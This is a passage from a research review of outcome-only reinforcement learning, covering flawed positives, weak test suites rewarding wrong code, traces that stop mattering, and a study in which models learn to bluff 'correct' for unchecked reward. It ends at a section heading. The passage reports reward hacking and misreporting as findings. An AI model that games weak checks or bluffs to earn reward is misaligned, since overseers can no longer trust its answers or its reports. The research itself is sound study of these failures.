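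In the ideal case, every sound trace reaches a correct answer and every unsound trace reaches an incorrect one. The formulas then reduce to √((1 − p)/p) and −√(p/(1 − p)), the advantages that GRPO gives to correct and incorrect answers, so checking the answer would be as good as checking the trace.

Wen and colleagues argue that a exceeds b because a model learns strong logical habits from the huge amount of text it is first trained on. They concede that this can fail, because a model may also have learned a bias that is wrong but often yields the right answer, and training could then reinforce it. If b were larger than a, both signs would flip and training would favour unsound traces.

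The gap may have been small in Kim and colleagues' chess experiment, since a model can find a good move without an accurate win rate. If so, the theorem would predict little pressure to keep the estimates accurate. This is a conjecture, since Kim and colleagues did not measure a and b.

The derivation also holds for any other property that makes a correct answer more likely. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to explain why R1-Zero's traces grew longer during training. Similarly, training should favour a shortcut such as "give check" if responses that use it find the best move more often than other responses do. Training can therefore push a model towards sound traces and towards a shortcut at the same time, and the theorem does not determine which effect will be stronger.

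The theorem also concerns average advantages, and inferring a larger share of sound traces from it relies on a simplified version of GRPO's update. The theorem gives good reason to expect improvement where a is well above b, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens.

### Tests on trained models

Wen and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an open model that another group made from it by outcome-only training on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested both on five sets of problems, with K up to 1,024 on three sets and up to 128 on the other two. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each trace three times. They reported results under three rules, which required one, two or all three verdicts to be favourable.

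On ordinary pass@K, the untrained model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every value of K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was wider on the 2025 questions, which came out after the cutoff for Qwen2.5-32B's training data, so the model could not have memorised their answers.

The other three sets gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the two models differed little, perhaps because the problems were easy for the untrained model or had appeared in its pretraining data. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva and the training data for DAPO-Qwen-32B, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The clear gains in mathematics therefore come from one pair of models and two competitions of 30 questions each.

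These results are also hard to reconcile with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found that the untrained model had produced at least one sound trace for most of the hard AIME questions it had answered. Those checks covered only a handful of questions, so chance could explain the difference. The judge may also have failed some terse solutions that a human reader would accept, because its instructions counted missing steps as a fault.

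In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wen and colleagues added an experiment on programming, where a guess is much less likely to succeed because the model's code has to pass a set of tests. They took a 7B model that had learned to imitate R1 and compared it with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which other developers had made by applying RLVR to that model. The problems came from six editions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. On most editions, AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a clear lead on ordinary pass@K, with K up to 1,024. Skywork-OR1, a second model trained with RLVR, also kept a lead on the sixth edition, entirely because of the medium and hard problems.

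Yue and colleagues had reported the opposite for other coding models, including one that also started from a model trained to imitate R1. The result seems to depend on how developers run the training, and Yue and colleagues' hypothesis does not hold for every model. But this comparison concerns the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues did not judge the reasoning traces behind the programs, so the lead does not show that the reasoning was sound.

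### The course of training

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to find out when reasoning improves. The run took more than two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% accuracy, below the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. At successive stages of the run, the same judge assessed the traces of correct responses.

The average share of correct answers with sound traces rose from the first steps and kept rising, on both easy and hard training questions. CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME improved noticeably within 20 steps of 16 model updates each. This is better evidence for the theorem than comparing two finished models, because it follows a single model and separates the soundness of the traces from the accuracy of the answers.

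However, the improvement was slow and incomplete. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the traces still contained flaws. GRPO is unlikely to remove them, because a group in which every answer is correct provides no training signal. On the hard questions, which the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound traces.

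The published version adds another test of quality. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces from different stages of training, on the principle that other models learn better from good traces. Traces produced after RLVR gave better results, and models fine-tuned on them matched the RLVR-trained model's performance on new questions without any reinforcement learning of their own.

This measures how useful the traces are as teaching material, which is only loosely related to whether they are sound. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, fine-tuned a model on 50,000 answers to questions about images and varied the proportion of flawed positives. Raising the proportion from zero to 30% lowered the model's score on We-Math, a mathematical test, from 63.1 to 61.3. On MMStar, a more general test, the score fell by less than half a point, and at 10% it was higher than at zero. If a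 model can learn almost as much when 30% of the traces are flawed, good results from fine-tuning are weak evidence that the traces are sound.

### Correct answers that hide bad reasoning

The main objection to the theorem is that it compares all sound traces with all unsound ones, whereas the reward cannot separate the two kinds of trace once the answer is correct. The first worked case, with p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, would give these results for 100 responses:

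| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 45 | 5 |
| Unsound trace | 15 | 35 |
| Advantage of each response | +0.82 | −1.22 |

A quarter of the correct answers (15 of 60) are flawed positives. Each has an advantage of +0.82, the same as a correct answer with a sound trace. Unsound traces have a negative advantage on average only because 35 of the 50 led to a wrong answer. In the second case, where a = 0.55 and b = 0.50, flawed positives make up nearly half of the correct answers.

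Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put the same objection as a formula. They assume that a sound trace almost always leads to the correct answer and that an unsound one does so with a small probability ε. If α is the share of sound traces, the expected reward is approximately:

α + ε(1 − α)

The second term is reward from lucky successes. A model can increase its total reward by reasoning soundly more often, which raises α, or by getting better at reaching the right answer without sound reasoning, which raises ε.

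The second route can undo the benefit the theorem describes. In the first worked case, suppose training leaves p and a unchanged but raises b from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the expected advantage of a sound trace falls from +0.61 to +0.25, and flawed positives grow from 25% to 44% of correct answers. Wen and colleagues expect b to fall as training weakens the false associations behind lucky answers. The theorem does not prove this, because it takes a and b as given at each step.

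A training example from Ye and colleagues shows how easily a model can be rewarded for reaching the right answer by luck. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find the fewest weighings on a balance needed to identify it. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. This cannot work as the model intended, because the two sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine. The model still drew several conclusions from the weighing and gave the correct answer, two.

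### How common flawed positives are

Ye and colleagues examined 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the language model Claude as judge, and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. *FAPO* reported 20% to 40% across three models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. These figures describe models before the researchers' own reinforcement learning, so they measure how much flawed reasoning the reward could reinforce, not how much it created.

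Lu and colleagues counted flawed positives during the training of a model that answers questions about images. Of the roughly 230,000 responses the model produced, 20,600 were flawed positives. That is 8.9% of all responses, or roughly 15% of those with the correct answer. The count is probably conservative, because they included a trace only if two other models both rejected it. People who read 1,000 of the rejected traces confirmed a fault in 95.8% of them. In one case, the model gave the correct total of four horses in a picture, but it had missed a real horse and counted one that wasn't there.

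In *FAPO*'s simulation of training, flawed positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) were common on questions the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. But this compares hard questions with easy ones, so it cannot show that training removes flaws. In a real training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose steadily while the share of flawed positives stayed at about 30%.

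This conflicts with the run by Wen and colleagues, in which the share of sound traces among correct answers kept rising. Both runs used the DAPO mathematics problems, but theirs trained a larger model and used a different judge. Either difference might explain the conflict, and no experiment in these two set-ups has varied one while holding the other fixed.

CoT-Pass@K can rise even when correct answers are no more likely to come with sound reasoning. Suppose that accuracy doubles from 40% to 80% while 30% of the correct answers still have flawed traces. The share of responses with both a correct answer and a sound trace rises from 28% to 56%, so CoT-Pass@1 doubles. But flawed positives also double, from 12% to 24% of all responses, and a correct answer is no more likely than before to have a sound trace. For someone who receives a correct answer, the share of correct answers with sound traces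 is a better test, and the two training runs gave conflicting results on that measure.

### Early help and later harm

*FAPO* argues that flawed positives, responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, help a model early in training and hold it back later. At first, the model may rarely produce a fully sound solution to a hard question, so a flawed positive is the best example available, and reinforcing it brings quick gains. Once the model can produce sound solutions, continuing to reward flawed ones entrenches unreliable reasoning.

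The theorem's formulas fit the first half of this account. If a stays at 0.9 and b at 0.3, but only 5% of traces are sound, the sound traces have a large expected advantage of +1.21, while the unsound ones average just −0.06. Training would then do very little to discourage unsound reasoning in general, and it would strongly reinforce any unsound trace that happened to reach the right answer.

The evidence for the second half comes from a preliminary trial in which Qwen3-32B identified flawed positives during training, and each received the same reward as a wrong answer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME improved more slowly at first than under ordinary outcome-only training but ended significantly higher, as *FAPO*'s account predicts. However, the judge was larger than the models in most of the comparisons above, and its verdicts carried information that an answer checker lacks, as would a rubric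 reward, which scores a trace against written criteria. Some of the gain may have come from this extra information rather than from no longer rewarding flawed positives.

### Errors selected by training

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied whether outcome-only training in programming teaches a model new errors or only keeps rewarding the ones it already makes. Such errors can be rewarded because a weak set of tests can accept a wrong program. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data.

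The training tasks were 250 short problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with about three tests per problem. A companion set, MBPP+, has about 105 tests for each of the same problems. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with the MBPP+ tests, keeping everything else the same. The experiment used three small models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and each version of the training ran five times for 400 GRPO steps.

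A program that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones raises the same problem as a flawed positive, because a wrong program gets the same reward as a correct one, although here the fault is in the answer rather than the trace. About 15% of the untrained Qwen model's passing programs were false passes of this kind. During training on the weak tests, the proportion was 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend. It was also flat in the Llama model and fell slightly in the DeepSeek model.

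Some false passes were correct programs, because some of the strong tests were faulty. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases from the Qwen model and confirmed a real bug in about 48% of them, so training did reward some wrong code. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was a false pass, so false passes received all the positive advantage in those groups.

Even so, the models did not learn to exploit the weak tests more often. New samples that Zhang drew from the untrained models already contained the same characteristic mistakes. For nine of eleven recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. Zhang concludes that the reward selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. This explanation came from exploratory analysis, so it is less secure than the preregistered results.

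On new problems, the Qwen models trained with the strong tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the weak ones, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no increase in false passes. The Llama result is less certain because the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

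The proportion of false passes stayed close to its starting level, much as the proportion of flawed positives did in *FAPO*'s training run. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding an error must make it spread, but it does not support the hope that training will remove such errors. The models were very small and worked on short programs, and a more capable model might learn to exploit weak tests over a longer run.

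## The view that the effect depends on the task and the starting model

In an April 2026 paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yu and colleagues report that outcome-only training on 40 kinds of puzzle made language models rely more on their reasoning traces for some tasks and almost stop using them for others. They suggest this is because a model can become more accurate on many tasks without needing a trace at all. Studies of graph search, bluffing and forecasting suggest that the effect also depends on other conditions, such as the difficulty of the training questions and the model's initial skill.

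### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turn causal importance into a number. Let p_T be the probability that the model gives to its own final answer after the full trace of T tokens, and let p_k be the probability that it gives to the same answer after only the first k tokens. Causal importance is the average gap between the two over every cutting point:

Causal importance = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T

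JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when p_k and p_T are equal. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose the trace for the egg problem has only four cutting points. The model gives its answer, 19, a probability of 0.1 at the first two points and 0.9 at the last two, and p_T is also 0.9. The four divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0 and 0, so the causal importance is 0.27. The trace can matter even when the score is well below 1, because cuts made after the probability has reached its final value add nothing to the score.

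To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues show a second model, GPT-4o-mini, the trace without the stated answer. They ask it for the answer twice, once with the original question and once without. The response scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ.

One of their trained models was asked to rotate a grid of numbers by 810 degrees. Its trace included an outline of a method and the fact that this is the same as rotating by 90 degrees, but not the grid itself. A reader who had the trace without the question would have no grid to rotate, so the trace would score 0.

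A trace can pass the sufficiency test with some of its steps missing, so a low score is stronger evidence that a trace is vague than a high score is that it is complete. The scores were almost the same when Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the reader instead.

### Results on 40 puzzles

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks whose answers a program can score. They included ciphers, small sudokus, letter counting and geometry. Yu and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-3B and chose tasks it could already solve some of the time, so that training had successes to reinforce. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight responses per question and up to 1,024 tokens for the trace.

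| | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which it fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between values before and after training | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between its change and the gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

Each measure fell in slightly fewer than half of the tasks, so these counts do not show that training usually makes traces worse. More worryingly, causal importance ended below 0.1 in 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the trace short barely changed the model's answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the answer was effectively determined before the model began to write.

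In a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met, and both measures rose. In a task about rearranging grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans. The most extreme example was a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. By the end of training, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's instructions.

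Values before and after training were correlated, which suggests that the starting model matters. If the model already wrote useful traces on a task, it tended to still do so after training. Size may matter too. After training, the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 had low scores on most tasks. The 7B version had higher sufficiency on more of them, but its causal importance was still close to zero on some.

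Yu and colleagues found that causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell in 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. But both can rise with a smaller gain. When they trained a model on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. In the 7B model, neither measure correlated significantly with accuracy. That model was already good at many of the puzzles, so it had less room for a large gain.

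Higher scores also do not guarantee sound reasoning. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which happens to have the same area. Yu and colleagues present the trace as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning. It is more detailed than the trace from before training, but it reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which neither of their measures tests for. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, warns that a correct answer does not show that the trace validly derives it.

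### Training models to answer directly

To find out whether the models needed their traces, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models on the same tasks with the same settings. They changed only the prompt, instructing these models to answer immediately without writing a trace.

On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were slightly less accurate than those trained to answer directly, by an average of 0.053. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the models trained to reason were more accurate by 0.18.

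This helps explain why the reward did not preserve the traces in the first group, where careful traces received no more reward than empty ones.

These puzzles might still benefit from reasoning, since the models may have failed to find a useful way to reason about them. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, accuracy ended higher when Yu and colleagues first gave the model enough example traces to imitate. So a task may seem not to need a trace only because a particular model can't yet write a good one.

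The comparison also groups the tasks by how training turned out, so it explains the results better than it predicts them. A developer who wanted a warning could first train a model to answer directly. If that model did as well as one trained to reason, the developer would have good reason to distrust the reasoning model's traces.

### A proof about graph search

Outcome rewards should influence a model's reasoning trace more when the model needs the trace to reach the answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that outcome-only training can teach step-by-step reasoning in such cases, if the training data includes enough easy questions. The proof is for a very simple version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

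In this task, the model receives a list of arrows that form two separate chains. The list might contain 4→7, 2→5, 7→1 and 5→3, in any order. The model is also given a starting number and has to name the last number in the same chain. If the starting number is 4, the answer is 1. The model can write other numbers first, and these form its trace. The attempt ends when the model writes the last number of either chain, and the model earns a reward of 1 if that number is correct.

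The efficient method is to follow the arrows and write 4, 7, 1. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that, if a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve every version of the task in a single step. However, the trace doesn't have to be efficient, since a model would get the same reward if it moved back and forth along the correct chain thousands of times before reaching the end.

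According to the theorem, training leads to the efficient method if enough of the training questions start near the end of a chain. The probability that each step follows the arrows can get as close to 1 as desired, and the training time needed grows with the square of the chain's length. The trained model can also solve questions that need more steps than those it practised on. But if every training question starts far from the end, the model barely changes, even if training time grows exponentially with the chain's length.

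Easy questions matter because an untrained model often loses its way. It sometimes jumps to an unrelated position, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Let h be the chance that it makes at least one such jump, and let S be its chance of finishing at the correct end if it makes none. Then:

Chance of a correct answer = (1 − h)S + h/2

If h is 0.3 for a question that starts near the end, the chance of a correct answer ranges from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on S, so better steps bring much more reward. If h is 0.99 for a question that starts far away, the chance stays between 0.495 and 0.505, so the reward carries almost no information about whether the steps were good.

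The proof also assumes that the model begins with a slight preference for following the arrows forwards, which training strengthens but does not create. Other assumptions, such as a one-layer network and updates based on exact average rewards, make the mathematics manageable. Real language models meet none of these simplifying conditions, so the theorem alone shows little about them.

Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of equations in which the value of one variable depended on several others. The model solved 52.9% of problems at difficulty level 15 after training only on that level, 96.2% after training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mix of only levels 1 to 10. They describe training on hard problems alone as a complete failure to generalize, which is too strong for a model that solved about half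 of the test. Still, easy problems clearly helped, even in a further experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels the same, so the benefit did not come only from greater variety.

A language model also checked the reasoning in 100 correct solutions to a simpler version of the task, in which the relevant variables form a single chain. It classified 98 of them as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating the values in order. This is good evidence that outcome-only training can produce a sound method when the task has no easy shortcut. But the check left out incorrect solutions and covered only one narrow task.

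### When bluffing pays

Many tasks offer an easier way to earn reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when a model will take it. In one experiment, the model reads a short Python program and says whether it contains a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, and a checker tests that input. If it answers "correct", it receives a reward without any check, even when the program has a bug.

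Let b be the reward for answering "correct" and r the reward for reporting a bug with a valid input. Let p be the chance that the model's input is valid when it reports a bug in a buggy program. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b. If k of the n responses in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts, their expected advantages are:

Bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

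Honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Training favors honest attempts when pr is greater than b, or pr/b > 1. Bottman and Oblomkov call this ratio the threshold for honesty. As in Wen and colleagues' theorem, training strengthens whichever behavior receives more reward on average. The formulas leave out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Including it would move the threshold.

For example, suppose b = 0.6, p = 0.75 and four of eight responses are bluffs. If r is also 0.6, an honest attempt earns only 0.45 on average, and pr/b is 0.75. The expected advantage is +0.075 for each bluff and −0.075 for each honest attempt, so training teaches the model to bluff. If r is 1, an honest attempt earns 0.75 on average, pr/b rises to 1.25, and the two advantages swap signs. Bluffs and honest attempts earn the same on average when r = 0.8.

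Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven settings, including logic puzzles and mathematics problems where the model could answer "I don't know". They counted honesty as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of cases, and this did not happen in any run with pr/b above 1. One coding model recognised 66% of buggy programs before reinforcement learning. After 100 steps it recognised none when pr/b was 0.95, and 74% when pr/b was 2.

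In the logic puzzles, the same reward had different effects on a weaker and a stronger model. With r set at 1.39 times b, a model with p = 0.66 had a ratio of 0.92, and none of its three runs stayed honest. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained the model further, which raised p to 0.77 and the ratio to 1.07, and all three runs stayed honest. The extra training had also made the model more settled on the other puzzles, which may have helped keep the runs honest.

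A model that starts just below the threshold can sometimes recover, because p may rise during training. On an easier set of logic puzzles, four runs started with a ratio of 0.95. The models became less honest at first, but their honest attempts also became more reliable, and all four recovered. For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts at random, without checking them, at the same initial average rate. Honesty collapsed in all four of those runs. Unlike the checked reward, the random reward did not increase as the model improved.

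The simple threshold leaves out the programs that really are correct. As the model learns to answer "correct" about them, it also becomes more likely to say it about buggy ones. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here κ (kappa) is the strength of this pull, and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both answers. For the coding models, κ started at about 1 and fell during training, so at pr/b = 1.25 one model's bug detection rate fell to zero before climbing back to 39%. When the reward for bug reports was raised further, to a ratio of 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

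The models could bluff without losing the ability to tell true from false. On the easier logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, and it could still separate the two kinds of puzzle after the model had started to bluff. Training had changed the model's reports much more than its internal representations.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about reasoning traces, because the models gave their verdict before the supporting evidence. All the models had fewer than four billion parameters, and most of the measured limits rest on a single run. Still, the results show that whether outcome-only training rewards real work can depend on how good the model already is at that work.

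### A model that stopped reasoning

SFT can also change the abilities a model has when outcome-only training begins. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* tested versions of Qwen3-8B on predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. A prediction counted only if the model chose the same idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 25.3% when it reasoned before answering. The table below includes DAPO and DrGRPO, which are variants of GRPO.

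| Training | Accuracy | Traces afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO without SFT | 72.7% | Incoherent, then absent |
| SFT on traces, then DAPO | 71.4% | Coherent |
| SFT on traces, then DrGRPO | 71.4% | Short and superficial |
| SFT on answers only | 77.1% | None requested |

The researchers penalized responses of fewer than 600 characters to stop the first model from dropping its reasoning, but the model then repeated the same three or four sentences. SFT prevented the collapse under DAPO but not the decline under DrGRPO. Under DrGRPO, the model sometimes chose an idea for being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Neither the task nor the starting model can explain the difference between DAPO and DrGRPO, so the algorithm must also matter.

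Accuracy did not reflect these differences in the traces. On a separate test set, the DrGRPO model scored highest of the four, at 67.5%, and the model with coherent traces scored lowest, at 61.8%. The descriptions of the traces come from reading the models' output, and the study includes no count of how often each fault occurred.

### Chess, mathematics and the remaining conflicts

The need for a reasoning trace could explain why Kim and colleagues found damage in chess while Wen and colleagues found improvement in mathematics. A model can choose a good chess move without accurately estimating the win rate, but it is much harder to guess the answer to a competition mathematics problem without working through it. Training models to answer directly on both tasks would test this explanation well.

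The 50-point rule works less well. It fits the chess results, where accuracy rose by 32 to 39 points and the traces got worse. But when Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, accuracy ended at about 44%, so it can't have risen by 50 points, and the share of sound traces still increased. A large gain in accuracy may often indicate that the model has learned to use its trace, but a model can learn to do so without one.

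The rule also came from the data it describes, and a claim that the effect "depends" can fit almost any result after the fact. Bottman and Oblomkov tested their account more strictly by recording a prediction before they ran three of the logic-puzzle experiments. They gave each run only a 4% to 13% chance of ending honest, and none did. Nobody has yet made a comparable prediction about causal importance or sufficiency on a new task.

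Several results remain unexplained. Yu and colleagues found that traces that were good at the start tended to stay good, but the chess models had high internal consistency after SFT and then lost much or all of it, although the two studies measured different properties. The two 8B chess models also ended with very different results, despite having the same task, reward and kind of preparation. Some difference between the models presumably mattered, but no study has identified it.

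The starting model might also explain why *FAPO* conflicts with Wen and colleagues on whether flawed positives become rarer during training. Wen and colleagues used a larger model, which may have had a wider gap between the success rates of sound and unsound traces. The two studies also used different judges, which could explain the conflict too.

Kim and colleagues' results on grade-school mathematics are the hardest to explain on this view. A model with 0.6 billion parameters probably needs to write out some steps to solve these problems, so its answers should have continued to depend closely on its traces. But internal consistency fell in both versions of the model. The models may have kept using the calculations in the trace while the conclusion written at the end stopped affecting the answer. Yu and colleagues' test of causal importance could show whether that happened.

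## What the measures of reasoning quality capture and miss

The same training run can look like an improvement or a decline, depending on the measure. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on chess, the model's internal consistency fell to zero, but it discussed more distinct moves per position (2.75, up from 2.07) and included more than twice as many of the engine's top moves. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the choice of metric can reverse conclusions about RLVR.

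The table below compares what the main studies measured. It includes one new study, *FaithRL* (2026), in which a language model compared each sentence of a trace with a reference solution. Before training, 51.4% of the steps counted as faithful, and GRPO did not meaningfully increase that share.

| Study | Measure | Instrument | Task | Change after outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Win-rate error, internal consistency | Program and chess engine | Chess | Worse in all four models |
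| Kim and colleagues | Correct arithmetic steps | Program | Grade-school mathematics | Slightly better in one model, worse in the other |
| Kim and colleagues | Internal consistency | Program | Grade-school mathematics | Worse in both models |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Legibility | People with 45 seconds per solution | Grade-school mathematics | Worse |
| Wen and colleagues | Soundness of traces behind correct answers | 8B language model | Competition mathematics | Better |
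| *FAPO* | Flawed share of correct answers | Language model | Competition mathematics | Flat |
| *FaithRL* | Steps that agree with a reference solution | Language model | Questions with reference solutions | Flat |
| *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* | Correct trace that agrees with the answer | Qwen3-32B | Questions about images | Generally worse |
| Yu and colleagues | Causal importance | The model's own answer probabilities | 40 puzzles | Worse in 19 |
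| Yu and colleagues | Sufficiency | Second language model | 40 puzzles | Worse in 17 |

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A model can write sound steps and then give an answer that doesn't follow from them, so soundness can rise while internal consistency falls. But some results conflict even when the measure is the same. Arithmetic and causal importance each rose in some results and fell in others, and *FAPO* and Wen and colleagues disagree about flawed positives.

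### Missing claims in the chess scores

The chess scores depend partly on how Kim and colleagues chose to treat claims missing from a trace, even though a program computes the scores and they look more objective than a judge's ratings. Each missing claim gets the worst possible score. A missing win rate counts as an error of 100 percentage points, a missing pawn score as an error of 10 pawns, and a missing continuation as no match at all. This rule stops a model from improving its average by leaving out claims about difficult moves, but it also makes missing claims indistinguishable from grossly wrong ones in the results.

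Omitting win rates also affects internal consistency, because a trace without them can't show which move has the highest one. Qwen3-4B's win-rate error of 1.0 and consistency of zero therefore probably both result from the model dropping one line of the template.

The model had dropped its win rates but not the rest of its trace. Its predicted continuations matched the engine's slightly more often than before (0.321, up from 0.297). Only 0.5% of its responses broke the required format, so the format check evidently did not cover win rates. Qwen3-1.7B had almost the same two headline scores but had dropped most of its analysis. It discussed about one move per position, and its continuations almost never matched the engine's.

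Omission might also explain much of the damage in the two 8B models. Let m be the share of moves without an estimate, and e the average error of the estimates the model did write. Then:

Reported error = m + (1 − m)e

Missing estimates could account for most of the decline on both measures. Assuming nearly every move had an estimate after SFT and the written estimates never got worse, Qwen3-8B's error would rise from 0.310 to the reported 0.452 if 21% of moves lost their estimate. The Llama model's would rise from 0.346 to 0.732 if 59% did. If the same shares of whole traces had no estimates and the other traces stayed as consistent as before, consistency would fall to 0.76 for Qwen3-8B and 0.40 for the Llama model, close to the reported 0.721 and 0.312. This arithmetic does not show that omission caused the decline.

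Kim and colleagues note that an outcome-trained model often gave nearly identical win rates to different moves or left the win rates out. This makes the win rates uninformative, which is different from contradicting the model's answer. For example, if a trace gives two moves win rates of 99.98% and 99.99%, choosing the first fails the consistency test by only 0.01 percentage points. This weakens the paper's claim that nearly 70% of the Llama model's predictions contradicted its own win-rate analysis, because some of those traces may have contained no such analysis. It also complicates the editing experiment, since reordering the win rates can hardly change the answer if they are missing or almost equal.

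Besides leaving things out, the models made some false claims, such as the near-certain win rate attached to an invented forced mate.

Researchers could separate the two failures with little extra work. They could report the share of moves with an estimate, then calculate error and consistency only where estimates exist. They could also start the template's sentence about the win rate and let the model fill in the number. Accurate numbers would mean that the model could still judge positions but had stopped writing its judgements down, while inaccurate ones would suggest that it had lost the skill.

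The score for identifying checks has a different weakness. It covers only moves that really give check, so a model that called every move a check would score 100%. Qwen3-8B's rise from 0.651 to 0.936 may therefore reflect an increased tendency to call moves checks more than a better understanding of the position.

### Three judges and a chess rubric

Free-form traces have no fixed lines for a program to read, so Kim and colleagues gave those to three language models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judge saw a summary of the engine's analysis before rating the trace on four scales from 1 to 5. Where possible, the final score was an average weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each number:

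Score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 2 and 0.4 to a score of 3, the weighted average is 2.4. This average keeps information that a whole number would lose, but the extra decimal places don't show whether the judge is right. GPT-4o gave one set of Qwen3-8B traces an average fluency score of 3.66, while Claude gave the same traces 2.27.

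To validate the ratings, Kim and colleagues compared Claude's scores for 50 traces with one person's. The rank correlations were 0.89 for relevance, 0.83 for clarity, 0.81 for fluency and 0.69 for completeness. These are encouraging, but with 50 traces, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.8. They also picked traces from across the full range of scores, which makes high correlations easier to get, because it is easier to rank a terrible trace below an excellent one than to rank two mediocre ones. With only one annotator, the check cannot show how far people agree with each other, and it did not cover GPT-4o or Gemini.

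The rubric gives high marks for clarity to traces with named moves, specific continuations, numerical evaluations and win rates. Kim and colleagues' own method, which also rewards checkable claims in the trace, trains a model to write such lines. The clarity instructions do not require the numbers to be correct, so an invented win rate could earn the same mark as an accurate one. The fluency rubric also does not penalize repeated formatting across moves, which the template produces by design.

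This biases the comparison between their method and outcome-only training without SFT, where only one model had learned the template. For Qwen3-8B, the average gap was 1.32 points on clarity but 0.36 on relevance, the scale that depends most on the engine's list of good moves. All three judges still scored their method higher on relevance, so the rubric probably exaggerates a real advantage.

The bias does not affect a comparison between two checkpoints of the same outcome-only run, because neither has learned the template. It also does not affect the program's scores before and after outcome-only training, which involve no judge. The rubric therefore gives us more reason to doubt the size of the remedy's benefit than to doubt the damage.

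### The judge behind CoT-Pass@K

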